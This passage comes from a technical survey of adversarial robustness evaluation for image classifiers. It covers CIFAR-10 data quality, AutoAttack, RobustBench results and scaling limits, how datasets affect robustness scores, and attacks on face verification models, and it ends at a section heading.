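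Correcting 54 labels can move a score by at most 0.54 percentage points. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) points out that the true number of errors may be higher, because the workers saw only flagged images. Even so, CIFAR-10's labels are far cleaner than CelebA's.

Near-duplicates are more common. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, paired each test image with the most similar training image, and one person inspected the closest pairs. They found 286 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set and 39 with one elsewhere in the test set, which together make up 3.25% of the test set. Most of these pairs come from the same photograph and differ by, for example, a shift in colour or position. An ordinary network correctly classified every test image that had a duplicate in the training set, although its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%. When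 Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures, the error rates of six networks rose by 0.41 points on average, and only two networks swapped places in the ranking.

Barz and Denzler did not test robustness, but we can calculate a worst case. Suppose a network scores 73.71% under attack, and classifies all 286 duplicated images correctly only because it saw near-copies in training. Its score on the other 9,714 images is (7,371 − 286) / 9,714 = 72.9%, so the duplicates have added 0.8 points. Barz and Denzler also mention a separate count by Recht and colleagues, who found that 8% of the images were duplicates. With 800 duplicates, the same calculation gives 71.4%, a difference of 2.3 points. That could change the order of closely ranked networks on a leaderboard, but it is small compared with the rise in scores since 2018.

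### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

Many defences have looked strong only because their developers tested them with a badly tuned attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needs no tuning, and combined four attacks under the name AutoAttack:

- **APGD with the usual loss** is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It takes 100 steps.
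- **Targeted APGD** makes the same kind of search with a different loss, and aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, checks the network's scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The automatic step size starts at twice the budget. At set points, the program halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, then continues from the best image so far. Croce and Hein found that the attack tends to stall after a few steps when the step size is fixed, so a developer who reports a thousand steps may still have run a weak attack.

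The second loss deals with networks that are extremely confident. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts a network's class scores to probabilities. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 6 and 2, with the correct class first. Its probability is about 98%. Multiplying every score by 100 never changes the network's answer, but it makes the other probabilities so small that a computer typically rounds them to zero. The gradient is then zero too. Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

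DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any wrong class) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication. The targeted attack uses a variant of this formula. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured accuracy. One network in their tests had 89.5% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy and 0% against targeted APGD.

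An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after all four attacks. Suppose a network classifies images 1 to 9 of ten correctly before any attack and gets image 10 wrong:

| Attack | Images it turns into errors | Score if this were the only attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Targeted APGD | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
| FAB | 2, 3, 5 | 60% |
| Square Attack | 1, 6 | 70% |
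| All four combined | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 30% |

Only images 7, 8 and 9 survive all four attacks. The combined score is 20 points below the lowest single score because the attacks succeed on different images. Square Attack is the weakest of the four here, but leaving it out would raise the combined score to 40%. Averaging the four scores would give 60%, which is the expected score against an attacker who uses only one of the attacks, chosen at random.

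On real networks, accuracy against the most effective single attack is usually only slightly higher than accuracy against all four attacks combined. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.28% against targeted APGD, the most effective single attack, and 44.04% against all four. Combining the attacks mainly protects against one of them failing badly.

### How much did earlier defences lose?

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components, most of them for CIFAR-10. The scores were lower than the published ones for all but one network, whose score differed by only 0.03 points. Scores fell by more than 10 points for thirteen networks and by more than 30 for eight. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results for budgets at or very near 8/255.

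| Defence | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
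| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |

The drops change the defences' ranking as well as their scores. Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training all appeared to beat Mądry and colleagues' defence by more than 10 points, but all three turned out to be worse. Anyone choosing a defence by its published score in 2019 could easily have picked one of them. Some of the original scores come from only part of the test set, but that can't explain differences of 20 or 30 points.

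Defences with random components did no better. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to cancel out the randomness, and lowered all nine published scores they checked, including one that fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Weaker tests can still overstate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one kind of network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In the same tests, networks whose adversarial training used only single-step attacks with a budget of 8/255 had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack.

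### What RobustBench accepts and leaves out

Anyone can submit a network to RobustBench if a public paper describes the method and the developers share the trained weights. Croce and colleagues then run AutoAttack on the network themselves. They accept entries without weights only temporarily, and mark them as unverified.

They exclude three kinds of classifier, because these can defeat standard attacks without being robust:

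- **Classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero**, such as those that round their input. An attacker then has to use weaker gradient-free methods or design an attack for the particular defence.
- **Classifiers with random components**, such as DiffPure. The answer for one image can vary between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the randomness makes gradients unreliable.
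- **Classifiers that run an optimisation for every image**, such as Defense-GAN, because gradients through the search are so hard to compute.

The absence of such defences from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that they are weak. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but prefer a reliable test of fewer defences. That seems right, because stronger attacks have often overturned results for the excluded kinds of defence. They say they will relax the restrictions if someone finds a standard test that works for these defences.

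AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of an accepted network. With k-winners-take-all, Square Attack lowered accuracy much more than the three attacks that use gradients, a warning sign that also appeared in the first Defense-GAN results. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered the score from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The leaderboard also has a "best known" column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, which is a better guide to robustness than the AutoAttack score.

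The average hides differences between the ten classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely from class to class, and that L∞ attacks reduced accuracy on deer especially sharply. The differences were generally smaller in more robust networks.

### From 44% to 73.7%

The table shows the main steps on RobustBench, using the best known robust accuracy. The networks are WideResNets, and the two numbers in each name give the depth in layers and the width relative to a standard network.

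| Year | Main change | Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | None | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy (TRADES) | None | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | Yes | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and better training settings | Yes | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
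| 2023 | Better image generators | 50 million generated | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | More computing power, better divided | 300 million generated | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Several entries differ in only one respect, so comparing them shows the effect of that difference. The 2020 project also trained its 70-16 network without extra images and scored 57.14%, so the extra images added 8.7 points. A 2021 project trained networks of different sizes, each with 100 million generated images. A small ResNet-18 scored 58.50%, a 28-10 network 63.38% and a 70-16 network 66.10%.

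The quality of generated images matters too. A 28-10 network from 2023, trained with 20 million images from better generators, reached 67.31%. That is 3.9 points more than the 2021 network of the same size, which used five times as many images. Other training settings may account for part of the difference.

The highest-scoring network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 networks for this test, all from 2024 or earlier.

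*VanillaBench* names a different network as the most robust, with 75.28%. That figure comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They took networks that others had already trained, including the record-holder, and inserted an extra operation before each activation function:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and otherwise output = a

Here a is a value inside the network, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of such values over the training images, and α sets the width of the band. The operation replaces every value near the mean with the mean, which is meant to remove the small variations that attacks exploit.

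Inside the band the gradient is zero, as it is with rounding on MNIST. APGD combined with BPDA, the approximation that Athalye and colleagues used on Defense-GAN, lowered the score from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. A second CIFAR-10 network's score fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the original. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original. There is therefore no good evidence that the operation makes a network more robust.

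A 2021 entry added a component based on differential equations to an existing network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by almost five points. Its score also fell, to 64.20%, when it was tested on adversarial images computed against the original network.

The record-holder's clean accuracy is 93.68%, almost six points below the 99.5% that *VanillaBench* reports for the best undefended network. The undefended network on the leaderboard is a modest one, with a clean accuracy of 94.78%. Across all the defended networks, clean accuracy averages about 7.6 points below that of undefended networks with the same or a similar design.

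Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images. MixedNUTS, an entry from 2024, does this and reaches 95.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.71% under attack. Its accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the record-holder's on clean images but four points lower under attack, which may be a good trade for a user who seldom faces an attacker.

### Would more computing power solve the problem?

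Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how far the current approach can go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images, and attacked each one with 40 gradient steps. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect training images, one of them is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the network's loss on the test images, which combines its performance on clean and attacked images. N is the number of weights and D the number of training images, while A, B, E, α and β are constants from the fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E does not, so more computing cannot bring the loss below E. In the formula, B and E are both larger when the generated images are imperfect. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this imperfection by the Fréchet inception distance (FID),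 which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match.

According to the fit, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate to get the best result from a given amount of computation, so a hundred times the computation calls for roughly ten times the weights and ten times the images. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million weights scored 71.59%, beating the 70.69% of the 2023 network, which had 267 million weights and used about the same amount of training computation. The formula's success on networks that were not used to fit it is good evidence that it works within the range the researchers could test.

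Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing. Training the record-holding model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because running a ten-step attack on every training image makes each training step take about nine times the usual computation. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate would require some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

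Both figures depend on extending a curve across about nine orders of magnitude, so they could be badly wrong. They also apply only to WideResNets trained with one method. A better method could have a different curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on finding more efficient training and network designs.

### When the attacked image no longer shows its class

The predicted limit could come from a flaw in the formula or a property of the test. To investigate, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. The three people also rated their confidence as high or low, and later classified the unaltered images.

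Assuming people would have been right on all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the formula predicts. That average implies an accuracy of about 64% on the 2,629 difficult images, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. The rest were mostly too ambiguous to recognise. The standard budget is apparently too large for the invalid images.

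Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The correction favours the network, though, because the team looked for invalid images only among its errors. Some of the 7,371 images it classified correctly may also no longer show their original class. The old label would still count as correct for those images, as it does for some MNIST networks when people read a different digit.

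The exact ceiling is also uncertain. Only three people took part, and they knew the purpose of the study. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, which means they also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. Some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise even before the attack. The attacks targeted one very robust network, and earlier work on larger photographs found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones. A different network would produce different attacked images and perhaps a different ceiling.

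## Why does the same method score differently on different datasets?

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST under their strongest attacks but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the MNIST attacks were allowed much larger perturbations. A dataset can change accuracy this much without changing the ranking of methods. For example, if defences A and B score 90% and 85% on digits but 50% and 45% on photographs, both drop by 40 points and A is still better. A developer choosing between defences needs the ranking to hold on new images, while an operator estimating how often attacks will succeed needs the accuracy itself to hold.

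A method's score depends heavily on the images in the dataset, even when people see the same objects in them. There is less evidence on how methods rank against each other. Large differences between methods tend to hold across datasets, but the order of methods with similar scores often changes.

### Changing the pixel values but not the picture

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested how much pixel values alone affect adversarial robustness. They made versions of MNIST with more grey and versions of CIFAR-10 with less, while keeping the digits and objects recognisable. They then trained a separate network on each version and tested it on images from that same version.

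For the digits they used smoothing. A filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, and the program keeps the brighter of the old and new values, which gives the white strokes a grey fringe. For the photographs they used saturation, which pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and at infinite p every value becomes 0 or 1. At p = 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.09.

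The table shows clean accuracy for an ordinary network, then clean and robust accuracy for an adversarially trained one. The L∞ budgets are the usual 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Version | Ordinary network, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
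| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 (less contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite p | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between p = 1 and p = 16, the ordinary network's accuracy barely changed, but robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 79.4%. At p = 16, the attack changed the network's prediction on only 1.6% of the images, so nearly all the remaining errors existed before the attack.

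One likely reason is contrast. Two pixels with values of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by about six times the attacker's perturbation budget. Saturation at p = 16 increases this to 26 times, so the attacker can hide a much smaller share of the difference.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether saturated images are harder to attack because fewer changes are permitted. A pixel that is already 0, for example, can only get brighter. They let the attack move pixels outside the range from 0 to 1, so that it could change them by the same amount on every version. Robust accuracy on the fully saturated photographs fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%, so the limit on pixel values explains very little of the difference between versions.

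The attacks on CIFAR-10 took only ten steps, and training on nearly binary images can hide a network's gradients, so the highest scores may be too high. The evidence for MNIST is stronger. Ding and colleagues also used a training method that comes with proofs of robustness, and could prove 97.0% of the rounded digits robust, compared with 62.3% of the originals. That difference doesn't depend on the strength of an attack, although it could partly reflect how well the proof method suits rounded images.

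A dataset that is harder for ordinary networks to classify can be easier to defend. On Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary network was 92.7% accurate, and an adversarially trained one was 65.3% accurate under attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced the same images to black-and-white outlines, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3%, but accuracy under attack with adversarial training rose to 86.6%.

They also made the CIFAR-10 photographs brighter or darker. This hardly affected ordinary networks but changed robust accuracy considerably. Two sets of photographs taken at different exposures could therefore give different scores for the same defence. The gap between MEDS-II and PaSC is harder to explain, because those datasets also differ in people, cameras and image quality.

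### Do more pixels help the attacker?

A common explanation is that larger images give an attacker more pixels to change. In Goodfellow and colleagues' example, an L∞ change of ε can shift a linear model's output by up to ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values.

If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, an attacker can shift the weighted sum by up to 0.25 on an MNIST digit, which has 784 values, and by up to 11.8 on a 112 × 112 colour face, which has 37,632.

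This comparison exaggerates the problem because the score of the unaltered image usually grows too. If the large image is the small one with each pixel repeated 48 times, a model can divide its weights by 48 and get the same score and shift as on the small one.

More pixels do help the attacker when the model relies on many weak clues. Ding and colleagues give two rules for labelling images of independent random pixels, each between 0 and 1. Under one rule, the label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can change the label only if that pixel is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is true of 20% of images. Under the other rule, the label depends on whether the sum of all the pixels is above d/2, where d is the number of pixels. That sum is nearly always close to d/2, and the share of images an attacker can change is at least

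1 − 1 / (4dε²)

With 784 pixels this is 96.8%, and with 37,632 it is over 99.9%. A classifier can follow either rule perfectly on clean images.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a more general limit, which holds for any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write it for an L2 budget of ε as

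share of images misclassified or open to attack ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The limit applies to any class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of all possible images. U is the highest density of images in that class. If every possible image were equally likely, U would be 1, and at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, at least 85% of images would be misclassified or open to attack. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so U is enormous and the formula sets no useful limit.

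Shafahi and colleagues argue that U matters more than the number of pixels. Simple images such as digits are tightly concentrated, so U is large and a robust classifier may exist. Photographs are more varied, so U is smaller. To test this, they enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones. This gave the digits about as many values as CIFAR-10 images (3,136 and 3,072), but networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to attack in L2, with or without adversarial training. So pixel count can't explain most of the gap between these two datasets.

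The enlarged digits contain no new detail, though, so the test is weak evidence about real high-resolution images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it inconclusive for that reason. They instead shrank high-resolution images to several sizes, which keeps the subject the same. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, both for ordinary networks and for ones designed to be more robust.

These results are compatible because Shafahi and colleagues prove that enlarging digits doesn't make robustness harder for the best possible classifier, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured networks that people actually train. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that classes become more concentrated at higher resolution, which should make a robust classifier easier to find in principle. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

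### Robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied two artificial datasets in which a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy on clean images. Each dataset has two classes, and the typical image of one class is the negative of the other's.

In the Gaussian model, every image is the typical image of its class plus random noise on each pixel. In the binary model, every pixel is −1 or 1, and each pixel matches the typical image slightly more than half the time. The models are similarly easy to learn without an attacker but very different with one:

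| Model | Examples for 99% accuracy | Examples for 99% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | Proportional to ε²√d is enough; no method can do it with fewer than about ε²√d / log d |
| Binary, linear classifier | 1 | Grows roughly as √d at the budgets a linear classifier can withstand |
| Binary, with rounding first | 1 | 1, for any ε below 1 |

The formulas leave out constants, so they show only how the number of examples needed grows. The square root of d is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 194 for a 112 × 112 colour face. At the same budget, robust learning would need about seven times as many examples for the face as for the digit.

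An example shows where the extra requirement comes from. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each pixel of the typical image is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If a learner uses one training image as its weights, new images of the same class score about 784 on average. The noise makes many weights too large, so the magnitudes of all the weights add up to about 1,400. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.6 can therefore lower the score by about 840, which is enough to get most images misclassified.

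If the learner averages 100 training images instead, most of the noise cancels out. The average score is still about 784, but the magnitudes of the weights now also add up to about 784. The attacker can lower the score by only 470, so almost every image is still classified correctly. Both learners are nearly perfect without an attacker, so measuring clean accuracy doesn't reveal that the first learner needs more data.

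In the binary model, rounding undoes every change smaller than 1, much as it undoes most changes to MNIST digits. In the Gaussian model, many pixels are close to 0, so an attacker can move one from 0.05 to −0.05, and its rounded value then flips from 1 to −1.

Experiments on real images fit this account. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified every training image correctly under attack but only 47% of test images. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy was small. In their experiments on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The gains from generated images on CIFAR-10 are also consistent with this account.

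The number of training images can't fully explain the difference in scores, because saturated CIFAR-10 has the same number of images as the original. The number of training images a network needs must also depend on the pixel values, as it does in the two models.

More data may not quickly close the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples, there are problems where an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but a robust one is impossible to learn from that many examples. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) finds that in simple models, extra data can widen the gap before narrowing it.

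### Are the classes too close together?

If a cat and a dog in CIFAR-10 had almost identical pixel values, no classifier could be robust on both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens by finding, for each training image, the closest training image from another class in the L∞ norm.

Two images can stay distinct under attack if they are more than 2ε apart, since an attacker can move each one by ε towards the other. The table uses the usual values of ε, including 0.3 for MNIST, although Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues used 0.1 for that dataset.

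| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

Restricted ImageNet is a selection of classes from ImageNet. The figures for Restricted ImageNet and SVHN leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

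Relative to the perturbation budget used for each dataset, the classes in CIFAR-10 are farther apart than those in MNIST, yet robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-10. Overlap between classes therefore can't explain the difference.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists when classes are far enough apart. The classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image remains less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

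A developer can't build this classifier from the training images, because it requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training photograph of a dog than to any training photograph of a cat. The proof shows that robustness is possible if the classes are as far apart as the samples suggest, but not how many examples a network would need to learn a robust classifier.

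The L∞ distance is also a crude measure, because a single very different pixel can make two images count as far apart. Ding and colleagues instead used average L2 distances to the nearest images of other classes. They lowered the contrast of original and rounded MNIST digits until these distances matched those of digits smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels. Robust accuracy was 89.6% on the smoothed digits, 94.9% on the original ones and 98.5% on the rounded ones, so distance between classes doesn't determine robust accuracy even within MNIST.

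An attack can change what an image means to people even when the dataset's own classes are far enough apart. People read a different digit in about a fifth of the MNIST images that Tramèr and colleagues altered at a budget of 0.3, although the classes are more than 0.6 apart.

### Ten known classes or two unknown faces

A CIFAR-10 network is tested on the same ten classes it was trained on, while a face verification model compares people who were not in its training data. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually protects the network's class scores, which are also what the attacker changes. Yang and colleagues trained their defended face models using class scores for the people in CASIA-WebFace, then discarded those scores and tested the models against attacks on the distances between embeddings of new people. Some robustness may be lost in the switch from class scores to distances.

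Adversarial training increased errors on clean images more for faces than for CIFAR-10, at least in relative terms. In tests by Ding and colleagues, it roughly tripled the error rate on CIFAR-10, from 5.0% to 14.6%. On LFW, the adversarially trained model in RobFR made almost five times as many errors as the least accurate undefended model. The networks and training images also differed, so the task may not be the only reason.

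Robustness is hard to compare across datasets. The median change needed to fool the defended face model was above 10 grey levels for both dodging and impersonation, so at a budget of 8 the model classified more than half of each kind of pair correctly. Mądry and colleagues' network classifies 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack. This difference doesn't show that faces are easier to defend, because face verification has one possible wrong answer per pair, while CIFAR-10 classification has nine per image.

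Scores also depend on how a dataset pairs its images. According to *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), the two people in an LFW impostor pair differ in age by 14.9 years on average, compared with 4.9 years between the pictures in a genuine pair. A model can therefore use age to reject many impostor pairs. Cross-Age LFW rearranges the pairs so that both averages are about 16 years, which removes this advantage without changing the task.

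To isolate the effect of the task, a researcher would need to keep the faces the same. With CelebA's identity labels, they could train one network to recognise a fixed group of people and another to compare people it had not seen in training, then attack both with the same budget.

### Does the best method stay the best?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues compared ten training methods on several datasets, using the same ten-step attack. Gradient regularisation and locally linear regularisation penalise a network whose loss changes quickly or unevenly near a training image. Robust self-training and TRADES both balance clean accuracy against robustness, and larger values of λ and β put more weight on robustness.

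The table gives accuracy under attack. The budget was 0.1 for MNIST, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet.

| Training method | MNIST, small network | MNIST, larger network | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.8% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Gradient regularisation | 91.0% | 93.7% | 21.3% | 62.1% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 92.1% | 95.1% | 22.1% | 52.6% |
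| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 96.5% | 97.7% | 39.6% | 79.2% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 97.0% | 98.3% | 40.9% | 79.7% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 41.8% | 81.4% |
| Adversarial training | 97.2% | 98.0% | 43.5% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 96.7% | 98.5% | 46.6% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 93.7% | 98.7% | 48.6% | 82.1% |

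The three weakest methods are the same in every column, but the order of the other seven changes a lot. For example, TRADES with β = 6 is the best method on CIFAR-10 and the worst of the seven with the small MNIST network.

The dataset alone doesn't seem to explain that reversal, because the same method comes first again with the larger MNIST network. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For the seven stronger methods, it is 0.71 between CIFAR-10 and the larger MNIST network, but −0.21 between the two networks on the same MNIST digits. Changing the network altered the ranking more than changing the dataset did. Many of the differences are under one percentage point, so the exact correlations deserve little weight.

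Ding and colleagues provide a cleaner example of images changing a ranking, since they kept the networks and the attack fixed. On the original CIFAR-10, a narrow network had 45.5% robust accuracy and one four times as wide had 43.2%. On images saturated at p = 4, the wide network led by 64.0% to 60.4%. The wide network probably did poorly on the originals because it overfit. Its accuracy under attack there was 90.3% on training images and less than half of that on test images.

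Changing other parts of a test can reorder methods at least as much as changing the dataset. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranked the same image classifiers under two attack procedures and found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two rankings. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) reports that the ranking of tools that protect photos from face recognition changed, apparently because of image preparation and thresholds. If two papers on different datasets disagree about the best method, the cause may be the test setup rather than the images.

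Settings can also favour the dataset on which researchers developed a method. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), adversarial training with settings designed for CIFAR brought only marginal gains on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. The paper suggests that the method needs new settings there, so it may rank higher with them.

TRADES and ordinary adversarial training allow one direct comparison between CIFAR-10 and faces. TRADES scored up to five points higher on CIFAR-10 in the table above. It also came first in Yang and colleagues' dodging tests on LFW, but only by a quarter of a grey level, so another training run might reverse the order. Both methods did far better than JPEG compression and the other image transformations, so a developer could reasonably use CIFAR-10 to rule out very weak defences before testing the rest on faces.

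### Four face datasets with similar conclusions

Yang and colleagues also ran RobFR's attacks on three face datasets besides LFW. They formed 5,000 pairs from YouTube Faces (YTF), a video dataset, using the middle frame of each video. CFP-FP compares frontal and profile pictures of 500 people. They also drew 6,000 random pairs from MegaFace, a much larger collection. They conclude that, for the same models, the overall findings about robustness are similar on all four datasets.

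For each dataset, the paper's appendix plots attack success against budget for all 15 undefended models, under dodging and impersonation and in both the L2 and L∞ norms. It also has grids showing how well attacks computed on each model transfer to the others. Because the models, attacks and image preparation stayed the same, a difference between datasets would be easier to interpret than one between separate papers.

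However, the appendix has no tables of median changes for the three extra datasets and no rank correlations. The curves can support broad conclusions, for example that all the models are easy to fool and small networks tend to be weaker, but they are poor evidence for the exact order of models whose curves nearly overlap. On LFW, the median changes for dodging were all within about 0.7 grey levels of each other, so a small shift could move a model several places in the ranking.

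Even within LFW, the ranking of the 15 models depends on the attack. The rank correlation between the change needed for dodging and the change needed for impersonation is about 0.56. FaceNet is among the three easiest models to dodge but the second hardest to fool by impersonation. A claim that the ranking is stable across datasets therefore also needs to specify the attack.

Yang and colleagues also kept the LFW thresholds for the other datasets. That is realistic for an operator who can't adjust the system to new photographs, but it affects the results on CFP-FP. A person's profile picture is usually further from their frontal picture than a second frontal picture would be, so some genuine pairs will be close to the threshold, or beyond it, before the attack. A model that handles profiles badly may look easy to dodge even if its embeddings are no more sensitive to small changes than another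 model's.

The comparison covers only undefended models, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training, JPEG compression or a detector would keep its rank on another face dataset, which a developer choosing a defence needs to know. A ranking may hold only partly from one dataset to another. In Goswami and colleagues' tests with grids, the same two matchers led on MEDS-II and PaSC, but VGG-Face fell from third place to last.

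## Which choices besides the images change the score?

Choices that researchers often mention only in passing, such as the threshold or the face crop, can change a score by tens of percentage points. Two papers tested AMT-GAN, the makeup tool for protecting photos, on CelebA-HQ with the same four recognition models and the same stated thresholds. One reports success rates of 35.1%, 77.0%, 16.6% and 50.7%, and the other reports 12.1%, 53.3%, 4.9% and 48.0%. According to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, neither paper documents the choice that causes the gap.

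### A stricter threshold helps one attacker and hinders the other

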